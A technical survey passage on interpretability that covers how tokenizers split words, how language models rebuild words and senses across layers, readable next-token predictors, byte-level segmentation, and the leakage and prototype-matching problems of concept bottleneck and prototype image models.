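The most widely used method is byte-pair encoding, or BPE. It starts with single characters or bytes, finds the pair of neighbours that occurs most often in a sample of text, and merges that pair into a new piece. It repeats this process until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size. The vocabulary of Llama 2, an open language model that Meta released in 2023, has about 32,000 pieces.

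Suppose the sample contains "read" five times, "reach" four times, "red" three times and "reapply" once. The first three merges are:

| Most frequent pair | Count | Words after the merge |
|---|---|---|
| r + e | 13 | re·a·d, re·a·c·h, re·d, re·a·p·p·l·y |
| re + a | 10 | rea·d, rea·c·h, re·d, rea·p·p·l·y |
| rea + d | 5 | read, rea·c·h, re·d, rea·p·p·l·y |

The first merge happens to produce "re", the prefix of "reapply", although the same piece means nothing in "red". The second merge joins "re" and "a" into "rea", because they often occur together in "read" and "reach", and "reapply" loses its prefix. In a larger sample, "pply" would probably become a piece too, since "apply" and "supply" both contain it. "Reapply" would then consist of "rea" and "pply", neither of which means anything.

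Real tokenizers produce similar results. *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs* (Feucht et al., 2024) reports that Llama 2 splits "northeastern" into "n", "ort", "he" and "astern", and "patrolling" into "pat" and "rolling". Some of these pieces are English words, but their meanings are unrelated to those of the full words. Capitalization can also change the number of pieces, as "Hawaii" has two with a capital letter and four without.

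In numbers, the same token can stand for different values. Some tokenizers cut digits into groups of up to three, starting from the left, so 12345 becomes "123" and "45", and 1234567 becomes "123", "456" and "7". The token "123" stands for 12,300 in the first number and 1,230,000 in the second, because its value depends on how many digits follow it.

### Tokens and morphemes in 70 languages

Morphemes are the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "book" and "s" in "books". *Evaluating Morphological Alignment of Tokenizers in 70 Languages* (Arnett, Hudspeth and O'Connor, 2025) compares five tokenizers' cuts with the boundaries between morphemes. Precision is the share of a tokenizer's cuts that fall on a morpheme boundary, and recall is the share of morpheme boundaries that it cuts. If a tokenizer splits "books" into "boo", "k" and "s", its precision is 0.5 because one of its two cuts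 falls on a morpheme boundary. Its recall is 1 because it cut the word at its only morpheme boundary.

| Tokenizer | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| XGLM | 0.23 | 0.52 |
| Llama 2 | 0.13 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 | 0.12 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 | 0.12 | 0.35 |
| BLOOM | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Even for XGLM, fewer than one cut in four falls on a morpheme boundary. Arnett and colleagues think Llama 2 has high recall because it cuts words into too many pieces. In several languages with non-Latin scripts, the Llama tokenizers even split single characters, separating a letter from its accent or breaking it into bytes, which leaves fragments that nobody could name.

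The comparison covers only words that divide neatly into a stem and a prefix or suffix, and it leaves out Arabic and Hebrew. In Arabic, the consonants k-t-b carry the idea of writing in both *kataba* ("he wrote") and *kātib* ("writer"), with different vowels between them. A tokenizer that cuts words into consecutive pieces cannot isolate that root.

Poor alignment between tokens and morphemes seems to do language models little harm. Arnett and colleagues found that alignment explained at most 2.4% of the variation in the models' test scores, and that better-aligned tokenizers were associated with slightly lower scores. Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, call splits that ignore morphemes "alien" and argue that they do affect performance. If the effect is as small as Arnett and colleagues found, a likely reason is that language models undo most of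 the bad splits.

### Joining the pieces

A language model represents each token as a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a series of layers. In each layer, a step called attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network then transforms each vector separately. Llama2-7B, the smallest Llama 2 model, has 32 layers.

Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024), in *From Tokens to Words*, looked for whole words in these vectors. They took 10,000 English words that Llama 2 splits into several tokens, and made nonwords by shuffling the tokens. They then used a simple nearest-neighbour classifier to distinguish words from nonwords using only the vector at the last token. Its accuracy was little better than chance in the first layers but reached 89% at layer 13. With the vector at the second-to-last token, accuracy reached only 61%, so the signal seems to depend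 on the word being complete.

They then randomly split words that are normally a single token, for example "cats" into "ca" and "ts". At each layer, they found the vocabulary entry closest to the vector at the last fragment. By layer 15, that entry was the original word more than 80% of the time. The method also recovered the correct word for about 40% of words with typing errors.

Words that always take several tokens have no vocabulary entry to compare with. For these, Kaplan and colleagues inserted the last token's vector into a new prompt with an instruction to repeat the word. With vectors from layers 5 to 7, Llama2-7B produced the whole word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as input. It could not reproduce 22.6% of the words with a vector from any layer.

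Feucht and colleagues tested whether the separate tokens remain in the vectors. They trained linear classifiers, called probes, to identify the current token and its neighbours from the vector at one position. At the last token of a multi-token word or name, the probes' accuracy dropped sharply in the early layers, even for the current token. Accuracy did not drop this way at other tokens. The network apparently overwrites "n", "ort", "he" and "astern" as it forms a vector for "northeastern".

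This suggests a way to list the units a model actually uses, by searching text for token sequences that the network overwrites together. Feucht and colleagues tried this on 500 Wikipedia articles and found only some of the models' units. For Llama 2, they recovered about 1,800 sequences, and 44.9% of them were multi-token words or names, but the list included fewer than 2% of the multi-token words in the articles. For Llama 3, only 5% of the sequences were multi-token words or names, though others were reasonable phrases such as "gold medalists".

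Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, traced where the joining begins. They compared pairs of artificially split words that shared one piece, such as "po" + "or", which Llama2-7B joins well, and "err" + "or", which it joins badly. They copied the output of one component from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the result moved towards "poor". Copying the attention output at layer 1 (the second layer, since numbering starts at zero) closed 53% of the gap. In pairs of ordinary words that did not need joining, a similar swap closed only about 6%. When the split words shared their first piece instead, the feed-forward network at layer 1 made most of the difference. They found the same two steps in twelve models, although some took up to ten layers to finish.

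Busigin and Pinter disagree with Kaplan and colleagues about the second step, in which Kaplan and colleagues describe the feed-forward networks as retrieving words from an internal lexicon. Busigin and Pinter gradually strengthened the output of the layer 1 network and found that the quality of the joined word changed smoothly. They take this to rule out the retrieval of stored entries one at a time.

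The splits that work best for a language model can differ from the ones that make most sense to people. Llama2-7B handles "ad" + "vanced" almost as well as the whole word "advanced". But with "advance" + "d", it predicts continuations such as "raft" and "iet", apparently because it treats the "d" as the start of a new word, such as "draft" or "diet".

An explanation in terms of input tokens can miss the units a language model uses for most of its computation. If a tokenizer splits "northeastern" into four pieces, someone could score each piece for its influence on an answer, but the scores would depend on where the tokenizer split the word. After the first few layers, the model mostly works with a single vector for the whole word.

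### One token with several senses

A token that is a whole word may still have several meanings. *Quasi-Orthogonality and Polysemy* (2025) describes how a language model starts with the same vector for "bank" in "central bank" and "river bank". Under one theory of how word vectors form, this starting vector is roughly an average of the vectors for the separate senses, weighted by how common each one is. If 80% of uses were financial and 20% were about rivers, it would be

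v(bank) ≈ 0.8 × v(financial bank) + 0.2 × v(river bank)

The starting vector can't show which sense of a word a particular sentence uses. *CoRe* (2026) confirms this using six ambiguous words, including "pitcher", "trunk" and "mouse", in photo captions. For each word's vector, the test finds the most similar vector from another caption and predicts the same sense. With starting vectors, it identified the word every time but the sense only 47.2% of the time, about the same as chance (47%).

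Language models use context to separate the senses of an ambiguous word in their later layers. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) studied three models with between 117 million and 32 billion parameters, comparing each model's vectors for the same word in two contexts at every layer. The vectors were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, while the models' predictions for the next token differed most in the final layers. Swapping late-layer vectors between contexts changed the predictions accordingly, so the vectors still carried the difference even though they were more similar. Judging meaning only by the similarity of late-layer vectors would therefore underestimate how well the model separates the senses.

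These models process text from left to right, so the vector at an ambiguous word depends only on that word and what came before it. Scott and colleagues give the example pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The two sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so the vectors at "bank" must be identical too. A person who wants to know which sense a model represents may therefore have to look at the vectors for later tokens.

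The vector at a word contains more than the word's sense. *ICA Lens* (2026) breaks down the vectors for "bank" in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, into statistical components. The mixture changes from layer to layer and includes grammar, position and wider context as well as meaning. Researchers also use other methods, such as sparse autoencoders, to try to split these vectors into features that people can name.

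### Predicting the next token from matching text

Predicting the next token is a harder test of tokens as primitives than classifying a document. A topic classifier needs only a few informative words, but a next-token predictor has to choose among tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step. The easiest method for a person to follow is to find earlier text that matches the current text and see what came next.

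Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, built such a predictor without limiting the length of the match. It finds the longest run of tokens at the end of the prompt that also occurs somewhere in its reference text, then calculates

P(next token) = (occurrences of the run followed by that token) ÷ (all occurrences of the run)

Suppose the longest ending of a prompt that appears in the reference text is "was educated at Tr", which occurs 50 times. If "inity" comes next in 45 of those places, its probability is 45 ÷ 50 = 0.9. A reader can open all 50 passages and check the calculation.

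Liu and colleagues tested the method on text from many sources, with 360 billion tokens of reference text. It predicted 47% of tokens correctly, compared with 29% for a 5-gram model, which uses only the previous four tokens. The median match was six tokens long. Accuracy was above 75% when the match was at least 15 tokens long.

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Language Modeling via Induction-head Ngram Models*, added a search for similar passages within the prompt. The idea comes from induction heads, attention components in language models that find an earlier occurrence of the current pattern and copy what followed it. The method uses exact matches where it can but also allows fuzzy ones. In a fuzzy match, each earlier place in the prompt adds weight to the token that followed it, and more similar places add more weight.

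*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025), the published version of the work, reports improvements of up to 25 percentage points over other readable predictors. This narrows but does not close the gap with large neural models. Matching can still succeed where a neural model fails. Liu and colleagues found that infini-gram was right more than 20% of the time on the tokens that were hardest for Llama 2 models to predict.

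An exact match shows which passages a prediction came from and how often each continuation occurred, evidence that a neural model doesn't normally provide. But the match doesn't explain why those passages are relevant. They may share six tokens with the prompt and be about something else.

Liu and colleagues found that infini-gram is good at completing long words, common phrases and names, but not very good at recalling facts. In "educated at Trinity College", the choice of "Tr" conveys most of the fact, because that token would be different for a student of another college. After "Tr", "inity" is easy to predict. Part of infini-gram's accuracy therefore comes from reassembling words that the tokenizer split.

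Exact matching also treats "the doctor advised" and "the physician advised" as different, although they lead to similar continuations. Fuzzy matching can connect them, but Kim and colleagues use a neural network to measure similarity, so a reader can see which earlier passage influenced the prediction but not why the network scored it as similar. As in the two-stage image models, the readable final step depends on features from a learned encoder.

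Neural language models do not seem to rely only on exact matches either. *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (2026) proves that a two-layer induction circuit can match contexts approximately, much as older n-gram models combined evidence from shorter and longer runs of tokens. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) distinguishes attention heads that copy tokens from those that copy whole concepts, although a few do both.

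Even infini-gram is readable only one prediction at a time. Liu and colleagues' indexes cover five trillion tokens in total and represent at least two quadrillion different n-grams, and nobody could read even a small fraction of those in a lifetime.

### Segments learned from bytes

If a tokenizer's pieces are poor primitives, a model could perhaps learn better ones from raw bytes. The Byte Latent Transformer, which Pagnoni, Pasunuru and colleagues (2024), in *Byte Latent Transformer*, introduced, cuts text where the next byte is hard to predict. A small language model first estimates the probability p of each possible next byte, and the uncertainty, or entropy, is

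H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + …)

The entropy H of the next-byte prediction, measured in bits, is 0 if the next byte is certain and 2 if four bytes are equally likely. A new segment, called a patch, starts wherever H exceeds a fixed threshold. With the same amount of training compute, this design matched Llama 3 at sizes up to eight billion parameters.

The patch boundaries depend on how predictable the text is, so they only sometimes match units of meaning. In a sentence about *Game of Thrones*, the "G" and the first "e" of "George R.R. Martin" are both hard to predict, but the rest of the name is easy. The model therefore makes one patch of "G" and another of "eorge R.R. Martin". The second patch is nearly the whole name, but no person would split the name after the "G".

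H-Net, from Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, learns its boundaries together with the rest of the model. A small network computes vectors for each byte, and the boundary score is

½ × (1 − similarity to the previous byte's vector)

Similarity runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The model starts a new segment when the score is at least 0.5, which means the similarity is zero or less. Training adjusts the vectors, and with them the boundaries, to improve prediction. An H-Net with two levels of segments averaged 58.2% on seven language tests, compared with 55.5% for a BPE model that used the same amount of computation. Both were at a scale of about 1.3 billion parameters.

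H-Net often splits English text into segments that a person would recognise. A one-level H-Net mostly cuts at spaces. In a two-level H-Net, the first level also cuts after the first few letters of many words, and the second often groups words that belong together, like "such as" and "the backbone". Hwang and colleagues describe the units as semantically coherent, but they judged this by looking at example sentences.

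A broader test was less encouraging. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, trained small models on 18 languages and compared the models' segments with morphemes using F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1. H-Net scored below 0.1 in every language, and its segments averaged about 17 to 18 characters in non-Latin scripts. The scores may be low partly because some segments are whole words or phrases, which people can understand even though they contain several morphemes.

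Vemula and Krishnamurthy also tested subword segmental models, which consider every way of cutting a word and weight each one by how well it predicts the text. These models scored from about 0.26 in Telugu to 0.65 in Hindi, consistently better than BPE. In English, the model first split "reaping" into "rea" + "ping" and later into "reap" + "ing". But training for prediction does not always bring the splits closer to morphemes. One Tamil word was split correctly after 450 training steps and incorrectly after 7,150. All of these models had about three million parameters or fewer, so larger ones might behave differently.

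*Zonkey* (2026) proposes another model that learns its own segmentation. *SOMBRERO* (2026) describes Bolmo, which converts an existing token-based model to work on bytes, so developers do not have to train a byte-level model from scratch.

Learned segments also suit a transparent model less well than tokens do. A tokenizer has a fixed vocabulary, so a linear classifier can give each entry a weight that a reader can look up. The Byte Latent Transformer groups bytes into patches and has no fixed list of them. Its patch boundaries depend on context, so the same word can be a single patch in one sentence and part of a longer patch in another.

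## Tests of learned concepts and prototypes in image models

A two-stage image model is only as easy to understand as the features its encoder passes to the final layer. Researchers have tried four main ways to make these features understandable.

### Four designs with a readable final layer

The simplest design leaves the encoder as it is and reduces the number of features the final layer uses for each class. Most image networks already end in a linear layer, but in ResNet-50 that layer has 2,048 weights for each class. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, fitted a sparse linear layer to the same features. On ImageNet, 20 to 30 features per class were enough to keep most of the accuracy. The sparse version they chose to study classified 72.2% of pictures correctly, compared with 74.0% for the original.

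The largest weights also account for more of a sparse layer's accuracy than of a dense layer's. When Wong and colleagues limited the original layer to its ten largest weights per class, its accuracy fell to 58.5%, but the sparse layer still reached 69.8%. They then showed participants five features that the network used for an unnamed class, each with its weight and some illustrations, and asked which of three photographs the network would score highest for that class. Participants were right 63.0% of the time with the sparse layer and 35.6% with the original, where chance was 33.3%. The features had no names, so participants had to rely on pictures of whatever activates them. Such pictures are often hard to make out for ordinary networks, and Wong and colleagues mainly show features from networks trained to resist adversarial changes.

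Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, learn the features and the weights together. Their self-explaining network computes

f(x) = θ₁(x)h₁(x) + θ₂(x)h₂(x) + … + θₖ(x)hₖ(x)

where neural networks can produce both the features h and the weights θ. The weights can differ from picture to picture, but training penalises sudden changes, so similar pictures get similar weights. A person can read the sum for one picture, but no fixed table of weights applies to all of them.

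Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola want learned features to preserve the relevant information, overlap little, and have an immediate meaning for people. Training enforces only the first two, by making a second network rebuild the picture from the features and using a penalty to keep most features inactive. To help people interpret each feature, the method shows the training pictures that give it the highest values. In a test on handwritten digits, one feature seemed to respond to diagonal strokes, which are common in 7s, and another to a stylised kind of 2. A person had to supply those descriptions afterwards, and unlabelled pictures alone cannot guarantee that a learned feature can be described this way.

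A concept bottleneck model avoids this problem by using concepts named in advance. In *Concept Bottleneck Models*, Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) train the encoder to predict attributes that people have labelled, such as wing colour, and the final step uses only those predictions.

Prototype networks use pictures in place of names. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet, which needs no labels except the class of each picture. Its encoder turns a picture into a grid of vectors, one for each region, and each prototype is a vector too. If d is the distance between the two, their similarity score is

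log((d + 1) ÷ (d + ε))

where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With ε = 0.0001, a distance of 1 scores 0.7, a distance of 0.02 scores 3.9, and a perfect match scores 9.2. The network keeps each prototype's best score anywhere in the picture, and the final layer computes a weighted sum of these scores for each class. Before fitting the final layer, training replaces each prototype with the vector of the closest patch from a training picture. A person can then look at that patch.

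*This looks like what?* (2025), a review of such models, gives three reasons why researchers consider ProtoPNet interpretable. Its final layer is a simple linear model, its decision depends only on the prototypes, and the prototypes reflect meaningful parts of the data. These reasons support two claims that people often merge. One is that a person can read the final layer, which computes the answer from the features. The other is that a person can follow the whole path from pixels to answer. The designs support the first claim fairly well, at least for one picture at a time, but none of them literally supports the second, because the encoder remains unreadable. A builder can at most hope to show that each feature reliably means what its name or picture suggests, however the encoder computes it.

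### One bird, from pixels to species

Koh and colleagues write a concept bottleneck model as two steps:

x → c → y

Here x is the picture, c is the list of predicted concepts, and y is the answer. The main example uses CUB, a dataset of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 yes-or-no concepts for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The final step for birds is a single linear layer.

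Suppose the picture shows a cuckoo, and consider only two species and three concepts, with invented numbers:

| Concept | Encoder's score | Weight for black-billed cuckoo | Weight for yellow-billed cuckoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black bill | 0.2 | 4 | −2 |
| Yellow bill | 0.8 | −3 | 4 |
| White breast | 0.9 | 2 | 2 |

The black-billed cuckoo scores 0.8 − 2.4 + 1.8 = 0.2, and the yellow-billed cuckoo scores −0.4 + 3.2 + 1.8 = 4.6, so the answer is yellow-billed. A birdwatcher looking at the photograph sees that the bill is black but looks yellow in the sunlight. Setting "black bill" to 1 and "yellow bill" to 0 changes the totals to 5.8 and −0.2, and the answer to black-billed. Koh and colleagues call this kind of correction an intervention. The birdwatcher only needed to recognise the bill colour, which is easier than recognising the species.

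There are three ways to train the two steps. Independent training fits the final step to the true concept labels. Sequential training fits the encoder first and then fits the final step to the encoder's predictions. Joint training fits both at once by minimising

(error in the answer) + λ × (error in the concepts)

so a small λ lets the encoder distort the concepts if that improves the answer.

### What the builders can show

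On CUB, the joint model got 19.9% of species wrong and the independent model 24.0%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. The encoders got 3% to 4% of the individual concepts wrong, while looking for the same concepts in an ordinary network after training gave an error of about 9%.

Koh and colleagues also graded arthritis in knee x-rays on a scale from 0 to 3, using ten concepts that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.42 for the joint model and 0.44 for an ordinary network. When the researchers replaced two predicted concepts with their true values, the error fell from above 0.4 to about 0.3. They could recover the ten clinical concepts no better from a self-explaining network, which had learned its features without concept labels, than from an ordinary network.

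This is an advantage over a black box, but the corrections were simulated using true values from the dataset, so the bird experiment in effect assumed an expert who never misreads an attribute. The x-ray model also ended in a small three-layer network. When Koh and colleagues replaced that network with a linear layer, which a person can read, they found that corrections helped less but could not explain why.

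In another test, the researchers pasted the birds onto new backgrounds, giving each species its own kind in training and then shuffling them for testing. The ordinary network got 62.7% of species wrong and the joint model 48.2%. Concepts evidently reduced the dependence on backgrounds, since many species share a wing colour, which ties it less closely to any one background. But an error rate of nearly half suggests that the model still relied on backgrounds a good deal.

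A readable final layer can also reveal faults. Wong and colleagues examined a classifier of toxic comments whose developers had tried to stop it from treating words for religions and other identity groups as signs of toxicity. A sparse final layer showed that the classifier now treated these words as strong evidence against toxicity. Adding "christianity" to some toxic comments changed its answer to non-toxic.

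### Scores that carry more than their names

A concept score is usually a number between 0 and 1, and a final layer can use small differences between scores that mean nothing to a person. If two pictures score 0.001 and 0.0001 for "is a four", neither shows a four, but the difference may still carry information about the pictures. Leakage can therefore include any information about a picture, not just information about other concepts.

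Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, tested for leakage with concepts that should have been useless. They removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, leaving equal numbers of odd and even ones. They trained an encoder on two concepts, "is a four" and "is a five", for which the right answer was now always no. They then trained a second network to predict from the two scores whether the digit was odd or even. True concept labels would have given 50% accuracy, but the scores gave 69%. Although the encoder was not trained to distinguish odd digits from even ones, its scores varied with the digits' general appearance, which is related to whether they are odd or even.

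Mahinpei and colleagues also studied a missing concept, using an artificial task with three independent yes-or-no concepts. The answer was yes if at least two were true. Any two of the concepts determine the answer when they agree, but when they differ, the answer depends on the third. The researchers measured performance by AUC, the chance that a model scores a random yes case above a random no case, with ties counting as half. With only two concepts, half of the yes cases and half of the no cases are uncertain, so a quarter of the comparisons are ties, and the best possible AUC is 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875. A joint model with scores for only two concepts reached 0.999, so its scores must have carried information about the third. Each score alone predicted the third concept with an AUC of about 0.75.

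Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, found the same problem in the knee x-rays. They trained models with one concept at a time and compared them with a model that received the concept's true value. The figures for the tenth concept are among the most striking:

| Model | Error with concept 10 only | Error with all ten concepts |
|---|---|---|
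| Joint | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| Sequential | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| Independent | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| True concept values | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The joint model was almost as accurate with one concept as with ten, although that concept's true value is a weak predictor of arthritis severity. The model's score for the concept had become a prediction of severity instead. Margeloiu and colleagues suggest that independent training may be the only version that works as intended. Sequential training still produced leakage in the digit experiment, although its results in the table are nearly as good as those of independent training.

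Despite these test results, a reader can still follow the arithmetic of the final layer and see that "bone spurs" has a weight of 2. But the reader may be wrong to conclude that bone spurs matter that much, because the number multiplied by that weight also represents other things.

An obvious remedy for leakage is to round each concept score to yes or no. In *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), rounding brought accuracy back to about 50% on artificial tasks where the concepts carried no information about the answer. But Mahinpei and colleagues found that a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can together describe much of what distinguishes one picture from another. They also found that neither adding an unlabelled feature to absorb the missing information nor removing the correlations between concepts stopped the leakage.

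Many recent models get their concepts from a vision-language model, which scores how well a picture matches a phrase, so nobody has to label the pictures. Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, show that the phrases in some of these models hardly matter. If the step from image features to concepts is linear and the final layer is linear too, the two steps combine into one, as they do in fastText. Suppose an encoder produces two features, a and b, and the best classifier is 3a + b. Now define one concept as a + b and call it "jurisprudence", and define another as a − b and give it a random string of letters as its name. The final layer can recover the best classifier exactly:

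2 × (a + b) + 1 × (a − b) = 3a + b

With enough concepts, the same is possible for thousands of features. Linear models of this kind scored over 85% on 100 ImageNet classes, whether the concepts were random strings or terms from Roman law.

Tapli and colleagues recommend a nonlinear step before the concepts, which stops the two steps from merging. With this step, accuracy fell from about 85% with relevant concepts to about 60% with random strings as concepts. Guessing among 100 classes would give 1%, so their conclusion that the nonlinear step forces predictions to depend on the concepts seems too strong. The step makes accuracy more sensitive to the choice of concepts, but a good score is still weak evidence that the final layer uses them as a person would.

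### Whether the encoder looks at the named part

A score for "wing pattern" should presumably depend on the wing. Margeloiu and colleagues checked this on the CUB bird dataset with saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect a score. The map for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and the maps for "leg color" missed the leg, with both joint and independent training. Their evidence is a set of example pictures, and they warn that saliency methods may not suit concept models. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023) used a different method and found that the bird's eye was often important for other concepts. Its models also made predictions about parts not visible in the picture.

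The CUB labels partly explain this. Koh and colleagues cleaned up the original annotations by majority vote, so if most pictures of crows show black wings, every crow gets the label "black wings", even one whose wings are hidden. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, October 2026) found that these labels agree with the annotations of individual pictures only about 82% of the time. An encoder that detected only visible attributes should match the labels about as often, so encoders that score 95% or more must be inferring some attributes from the species. Some of the disagreement comes from annotators' mistakes, but even where annotators were certain, agreement rose only to about 84%.

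The audit also measured how well the concepts alone identify a species. The best classifier trained on annotations of individual pictures was 37.5% accurate, far below the 70% or more that concept models usually report. This isn't a strict limit, because a single annotator labelled each picture, and an encoder may detect shades of colour that a yes-or-no label omits. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, treat the same 112 concepts as complete because they predict the species perfectly. That is true of the majority-vote labels, which work much like an identifying code for each species, but not of what an annotator can see in one photograph.

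Saralajew and colleagues distinguish two possible sources of the extra accuracy: the final step may bypass the concept scores, or the scores themselves may contain information about the species. To test for a bypass, they tried to predict the species from the concept scores alone, using an ordinary joint bottleneck and a concept embedding model, which represents each concept with a vector as well as a score. With majority-vote labels, the embedding model was 76.9% accurate, but predictions from its scores alone were only 69.7% accurate. With labels for individual pictures, the gap grew from 7 points to 15. The embedding model's scores therefore don't show everything that its final step uses. For the ordinary bottleneck, the gap was about 4 points with majority-vote labels and 1 point with individual labels, though different training methods may account for part of these gaps.

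To find out how species information gets into the scores, the audit replaced ResNet-50 with BagNets, which compute each feature from a small patch. It trained the encoders on concepts only, and then measured how well a linear classifier could identify the species from their scores:

| Encoder | Concepts predicted correctly | Species identified from the scores |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, whole picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
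| BagNet, 33-pixel patches | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel patches | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel patches | 76.2% | 15.9% |

Much of the species information evidently came from combining distant parts of the picture. Some of the drop must have other causes, since smaller patches also make the encoder worse at recognising real attributes, and replacing a network can change more than its patch size. With 33-pixel patches, joint training raised species accuracy from 43% to 55% but reduced concept accuracy from 90% to 71%, which is consistent with the leakage that Margeloiu and colleagues found.

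Small patches do not ensure that an encoder uses the right part of the image. Saralajew and colleagues checked whether each concept's score peaked near the part the concept describes. With majority-vote labels, the score peaked near the right part 80% of the time for concepts about the head and 18% of the time for those about the body. The species determines every one of these labels, and the head is the best clue to the species, so the encoder could predict belly colour from the head. With labels for individual pictures, the figures were 59% and 46%.

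They also blurred the part that a concept names. The scores of the 33-pixel model, which run from −1 to 1, fell by 0.44 on average, much more than when they blurred a random area. The embedding model's scores, which run from 0 to 1, fell by only 0.03, yet the species it predicted changed in 19% of cases, so someone checking the scores would have seen little sign of those changes.

These results concern the step from pixels to concepts, but they also show why correcting a concept can go wrong. If "curved beak" served during training as a clue to the species as a whole, the final layer weights it accordingly. A person who then enters a judgment about the beak supplies a different kind of information.

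### Prototypes that match only inside the network

A prototype network does not use concept labels, but it depends on the assumption that the network scores two patches as similar exactly when they look similar to a person. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (Hoffmann, Fanconi et al., 2021) tested both directions of this assumption with three ProtoPNets trained on CUB.

The "head on stomach" experiment started with pictures of birds that the network classified correctly. The researchers chose a prototype that matched a sensible place, such as another bird's head, and searched for a small change to the picture that would move the best match somewhere absurd. No pixel value could change by more than 8 out of 255, about 3% of the full range, which is too little for a person to notice. In the examples they show, the prototype of a head then matched a stomach, sometimes with a higher score than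 it had for the real head. Scores were often 4 or more, which is very high for these networks, and every picture was still classified correctly. The final layer added up its evidence as before, but the explanation "this looks like that" no longer made sense.

The other experiment involved no deliberate attack. Hoffmann and colleagues chose 100 of the 200 species at random and saved their training pictures as low-quality JPEGs. They compared compressed and uncompressed copies of the same test picture. People can barely tell the copies apart, but the similarity scores fell sharply without the compression. The network had apparently learned to use traces of JPEG compression as evidence for those species, and a picture of a matching wing or head doesn't reveal this. Hospitals could easily have a similar problem if most images of a disease came from one scanner.

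Hoffmann and colleagues present their results as a call for caution and do not dispute that prototypes are generally useful. They show examples but do not report the share of pictures affected, and they found that training on altered pictures made the matches more robust but somewhat reduced accuracy. Later measurements suggest that the problem also occurs without attacks. *OPAL* (2026) lists ProtoPNet's scores on CUB as 28.3% for consistency, the share of prototypes that land on the same body part in different pictures, and 56.7% for stability, the share that stay on the same part after a slight disturbance. *ProtoQuant* (2026) describes a test that changes only the area outside the highlighted match and checks whether the match moves. The match can move because a deep encoder's vector for one region also depends on the rest of the picture.

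### The dispute over leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* that some leakage is necessary, although most researchers who study leakage treat it as a fault to remove. No model can be accurate using only the listed concepts if the list omits an important one, such as scales for recognising reptiles. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete, because labelling is expensive and nobody can foresee every concept a task will need.

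The paper calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the extra features carry the information about the answer that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that all the model's information about a named concept is in the part that a person changes when correcting that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term that measures the error in the answer after every named concept is set to its true value.

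The test case was a CUB model with only 22 named concepts. A hybrid model had 500 unlabelled features as well, and an independent bottleneck had none:

| | Hybrid, with leakage | Independent, without |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUC for named concepts | 93.7% | 93.9% |

The hybrid also responded well to corrections. Its final layer was linear, so Espinosa Zarlenga could compare its five largest weights for each species with those of the independent model. On average, 4.31 of the five belonged to the same concepts. Two independent models that differed only in their random starting points shared 4.45, while a hybrid trained without the extra term shared 2.01 with the independent model. Espinosa Zarlenga then asks the critics by which definition of interpretability the hybrid is worse, and concludes that most of their complaints are too vague to test.

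The leaky model is less interpretable by at least one stated definition. Lipton's decomposability requires every input of a model to have an intuitive explanation. If the 22 concepts match their names, the independent model's final layer meets that condition, but the hybrid's does not because it has 500 unnamed inputs. The accuracy figures suggest that these inputs matter a great deal. For at least a quarter of the pictures, the hybrid gets the species right and the independent model gets it wrong, probably because of information that the named concepts lack. Comparing the five largest weights cannot detect this, since hundreds of smaller weights can add up to more than five large ones. Leakage inside the concept scores themselves also makes a model less interpretable under Marconato and colleagues' definition of alignment, which requires each feature to depend on only one concept.

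Espinosa Zarlenga anticipates part of this objection, accepting that a person who sees only the concepts cannot fully reconstruct a leaky model's reasoning, but replies that a model without leakage cannot fully explain its predictions either if the list of concepts is incomplete. This seems to confuse explaining birds with explaining the model's calculation. An incomplete list limits what the independent model can explain about birds, which is why it makes more mistakes, but its final calculation is still fully visible, even when the prediction is wrong.

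The paper's argument about usefulness is stronger. Many people would reasonably prefer a partly explained model that is right 73% of the time to one with a readable final layer that is right 48% of the time. The paper is also right that critics often leave "interpretable" undefined, and that the hybrid is no worse on the usual measures of concept accuracy and response to correction. Neither model has a readable encoder, so the choice between them affects only the claim that the final layer is readable.

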